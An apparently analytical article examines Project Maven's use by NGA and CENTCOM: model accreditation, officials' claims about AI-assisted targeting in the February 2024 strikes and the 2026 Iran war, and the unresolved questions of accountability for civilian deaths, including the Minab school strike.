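Whitworth gave his fullest public answer on quality at the Council on Foreign Relations, when an audience member asked about accountability. He said that everyone who touches the code takes the agency's ethics course, GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. It covers principles from the laws of war, including distinction and proportionality. NGA was also arranging to offer it to military commands, where people act on the detections. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (2026) describes a separate, standard eight-hour course that teaches soldiers to operate the platform, which instructors still had to develop early that year.

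In August 2024, Whitworth announced an NGA pilot for accrediting models. It has four levels, and a model has to pass each one before moving up. At the first level, assessors review the documentation and the training and certification of the people involved. At the second, they examine the data used to build the model, and at the third, they compare its outputs with its inputs. Whitworth didn't describe the fourth and said NGA probably wouldn't reach it for a while. A model could presumably be accredited at a lower level before assessors had looked closely at its results.

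Whitworth was open about this emphasis on process. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes him defining accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness" of a program's development and test procedures. Such an evaluation should help a commander avoid a badly built model, but it doesn't measure how often a well-built one will be wrong in snow.

By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by another intelligence agency. Whitworth announced this but didn't give the models' levels or test scores, or say how many other models Maven was running. Two in nine months is slow for a process he wanted to make "swift and repeatable", though NGA first had to work out its criteria.

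In September 2024, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA announced a joint evaluation of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). They have since finished it, but the report and its single recommendation are classified, according to the listing for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. The listing still marks the recommendation as open.

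## Maven in the 2024 Middle East strikes and other operations

Whitworth said more than once that Maven had affected real operations. He first said so in the May 2023 keynote, when he referred to the nation's "most important operations". In October 2024 he told a Defense Department technology conference in Omaha that NGA Maven was "being employed by real-world combat commanders", according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA Director Discusses Agency's Future with GEOINT AI during DOD IT Conference*.

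Neither statement names an operation or describes what Maven did in one. The first statement was probably not about air strikes in the Middle East. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, later said that US forces there had only tried the algorithms in exercises until Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, five months after the keynote. Ukraine is more likely, since the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to help Ukrainian forces since 2022. Whitworth may also have meant work other than targeting. In the same speech, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency published, he listed "maritime domain awareness" (keeping track of ships) among the ways Maven was helping the commands.

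The October claim is easier to accept because by then Moore had described CENTCOM's use of Maven in much more detail.

### The strikes of 2 February 2024

On 28 January 2024 an attack on a base in Jordan killed three US service members. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias, and on 2 February its bombers and fighters hit seven facilities in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Moore told Bloomberg News, in *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, that machine learning algorithms developed under Project Maven had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes on 2 February. The National ran a version of the same story, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, dated 26 February.

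Moore also said that AI had helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia, were attacking merchant ships. CENTCOM said it had destroyed several of these launchers and vessels in February. Bloomberg called Moore's comments the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using computer vision to identify enemy targets that it then hit.

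Moore credited Maven only with helping to find potential targets. She said CENTCOM did not use it to verify targets or to deploy weapons against them. CENTCOM had experimented with an AI recommendation engine in exercises in late 2023, but the engine "frequently fell short" of humans when it proposed an order of attack or the best weapon. Moore said a person checked the result of every step that involved AI.

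She was confident that these checks worked because "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". Some mistakes are obvious, such as when a model marks a shadow in an empty desert as a truck. But if a model marks a farmer's truck as a militia's, the detection will look reasonable on the screen. The models identified only about 60 percent of objects correctly in tests, so the people checking would have had to deal with many mistakes of both kinds.

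It is also unclear how much Maven contributed on 2 February. The link to the 85 strikes comes from Bloomberg's paraphrase, and Moore's quoted words are more general: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." To "narrow down" targets could mean finding new ones or shortening a list that analysts already had. The Pentagon said the strikes hit militia operations centers and drone storage as well as rockets and missiles. US intelligence may have known about some of those buildings for years, and overhead images don't show who works inside them. Computer vision is better suited to launchers and boats, because they have recognizable shapes and analysts must find them again each time they move. The part of the interview about Yemen and the Red Sea, which has had less attention, may therefore be a better guide to what Maven did for CENTCOM.

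Accounts also differ on what was counted. Bloomberg wrote of more than 85 air strikes, while Airwars writes of strikes against more than 85 targets. The two counts can differ because one aircraft can hit several targets in one mission and several bombs can fall on one target. "Targets" seems more natural for an attack on seven facilities. That would be about 12 per facility, which could be individual buildings, launchers and stores. On the Airwars reading, 85 is also roughly the total for the whole night. Moore would then have been saying that Maven helped with the operation as a whole, and it would still be unclear how many of the individual targets depended on a detection.

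### What Whitworth would confirm

Whitworth was much more guarded than Moore when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations. He probably spoke in the second half of November 2024, because the moderator mentioned nuclear guidance that Vladimir Putin had just signed. The moderator, Massimo Calabresi of *Time*, asked whether Maven was in use in Ukraine and in Israel's war. According to the Council's transcript, Whitworth declined to say where it was used for real-world operations. He said only that there were "really happy four-star commanders" at places like European Command, CENTCOM and Space Command, and that "this isn't an experiment."

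Commanders' satisfaction with Maven is weak evidence about its role in strikes. The head of Space Command presumably wasn't conducting strikes, and a commander may like Maven mainly because it puts all their data on one map.

An audience member then asked Whitworth about a hypothetical armed group that fired missiles at ships from launchers disguised as civilian vehicles. Whitworth joked that he wondered what the man was alluding to, but answered only in general terms. Calabresi told him that Maven's deployment in the Red Sea and Yemen was public knowledge. Whitworth replied, "I don't know if CENTCOM talks about what they employ", and said he was very pleased with NGA's relationship with the command. CENTCOM's Moore had discussed the command's use of Maven nine months earlier.

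Whitworth almost certainly knew how CENTCOM used Maven. Earlier in the conversation he had said that about 1,500 NGA employees worked forward with the military, with as many as 130 at the more active commands. But he also described them as "effectively assigned" to the commander they served, and an agency in that position would normally let the command decide what to disclose about its own operations. His silence is therefore no reason to doubt Moore, but the public confirmation of Maven's role in the February strikes came from her, not from Whitworth.

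### Decision aid or weapons system

Whitworth said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Maven helped commanders reach decisions but was "not a decision-maker".

Whitworth said autonomous targeting was not the American way of war for offensive operations but probably was for defensive ones, though he deferred to his superiors on the point. His 2023 warning about taking people out of decisions concerned force against "unwitting actors", so it would not cover a system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile.

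General Christopher Donahue and Emelia Probasco consider Maven a weapons system. Donahue commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it was using Maven to help Ukraine, and Probasco wrote the CSET study of the corps's work. Their view doesn't strictly contradict Whitworth's, since a warship's radar is part of a weapons system even though it doesn't decide to fire.

Whether Maven is called an aid or a weapons system matters mostly when something goes wrong, because the label affects who is responsible. A commander who acts on a false detection from an aid has taken bad advice and is responsible for that decision. In a weapons system, the false detection is also a malfunction, and the people who built, tested and approved the model share responsibility. Whitworth talked about Maven as an aid, but he also said NGA had based its accreditation levels for AI models on the scale the military uses to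 estimate collateral damage, which fits a weapons system better.

Manson's reporting suggests that "aid" also understates how much of the work the software does. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about her book, she described a decision cycle that involved a person at six points. By 2023 and 2024, she said, Maven Smart System was replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Whitworth's statement is accurate about that last step, but a commander who approves a target depends on all the earlier steps.

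Pentagon policy doesn't require a human in the loop either, as Manson pointed out. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean something closer to supervision. When Whitworth said that machines deciding whom to hit was "certainly not what I've been instructed to do", he was describing his instructions at the time. Later leaders could give different instructions and still comply with the policy.

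### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

A civilian death in the strikes later provided an unusually direct test of Moore's claim. On the night of 2 February 2024, a US weapon hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few meters away. His brother Anmar described the scene to Airwars, which investigated the case with *The Independent*. The Pentagon sent the family a condolence letter dated 29 January 2025 that didn't explain what had happened. In a review released that summer, it acknowledged that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

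The investigation, published in March 2026, based its argument on the US military's acknowledgment that it had killed al-Rawi and a statement by CENTCOM's technology chief that AI had helped identify that night's targets. If both statements apply to the strike that killed him, he is the first civilian whose death in an AI-assisted strike any military has acknowledged.

The reporters asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson answered that, after an internal investigation, there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

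The two answers can both be true if the internal investigation never looked for AI, though Airwars presents the second as an apparent contradiction of the first. The investigation may well not have looked. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and says they mainly try to establish whether civilians were harmed. None had examined the technology used to choose the target. Such an inquiry would find no indication of AI whether or not AI had played a part, so the first answer is very weak evidence that AI was not used.

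The second answer is hard to reconcile with Moore's interview. If "more than 85" covered everything the United States hit that night, it must have included the strike that killed al-Rawi. CENTCOM could be unsure only if Moore meant a smaller group of strikes, or if the night's total had become attached to a looser claim about Maven's help. The spokesperson did not say in the published answers that Moore was wrong.

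Even if Maven did detect the car, a Maven error may not have caused the death. A model can correctly find a vehicle, analysts can have good reasons to approve it as a target, and the blast can still kill a bystander. The mistake would then be in the check for people nearby or in a decision to accept the risk. The available evidence doesn't establish what the intended target was.

To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know whether a model had marked the target, whether anybody looked at that detection before proposing a strike, and what other intelligence supported the strike. Maven Smart System may supply some of this information. People told Manson that it could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so others can trace a decision afterwards. Perhaps nobody kept those records for February 2024, or perhaps the spokesperson had no access to them.

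The missing records are as much of a problem for Maven's supporters as for its critics. If CENTCOM can't establish whether AI contributed to a strike that killed a civilian, it presumably can't do so for strikes that went well either. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

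The Pentagon now has fewer people to do such assessments. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started a program to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. CENTCOM's team for this work went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

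### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

Whitworth had been out of office for three months when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, so none of his claims covers the war in which US forces have used Maven most heavily. O'Connor reports that they had struck 13,000 targets within a month.

CENTCOM at first confirmed less than Moore had in 2024. In March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools", but he didn't name Maven. Manson told Hendrix in April that she had identified the platform in her own reporting as Maven Smart System, which was running Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, as well as computer vision. She cautioned that the number of targets wasn't necessarily the result of AI.

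By May, senior US officials had said that the platform helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons to attack them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Two years earlier, Moore had said that AI was often worse than people at choosing weapons. The software may have improved since then, and language models are one obvious difference, but the officials' account includes no test results.

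The war's most disputed strike came on its first day, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts go as high as 175. Two US officials said in March that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The school complex had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound and, according to Prospect, appears that way in satellite images from 2013.

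The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had considered early on whether AI was to blame for the strike on an Iranian school. GZERO Media warned that AI can become the focus when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it, and said outdated intelligence was the likely cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

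Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If both are right, Maven was used as the decision aid Whitworth had described, and a person acted on its bad recommendation.

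It is still unclear which part of Maven failed, if any did. NGA's models could have misread an image. Or the platform could have passed on an old record that listed the site as military, in which case better computer vision might not have helped. CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In 2024, Moore said CENTCOM did not use Maven to verify targets.

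A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. O'Connor reported that as of 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.
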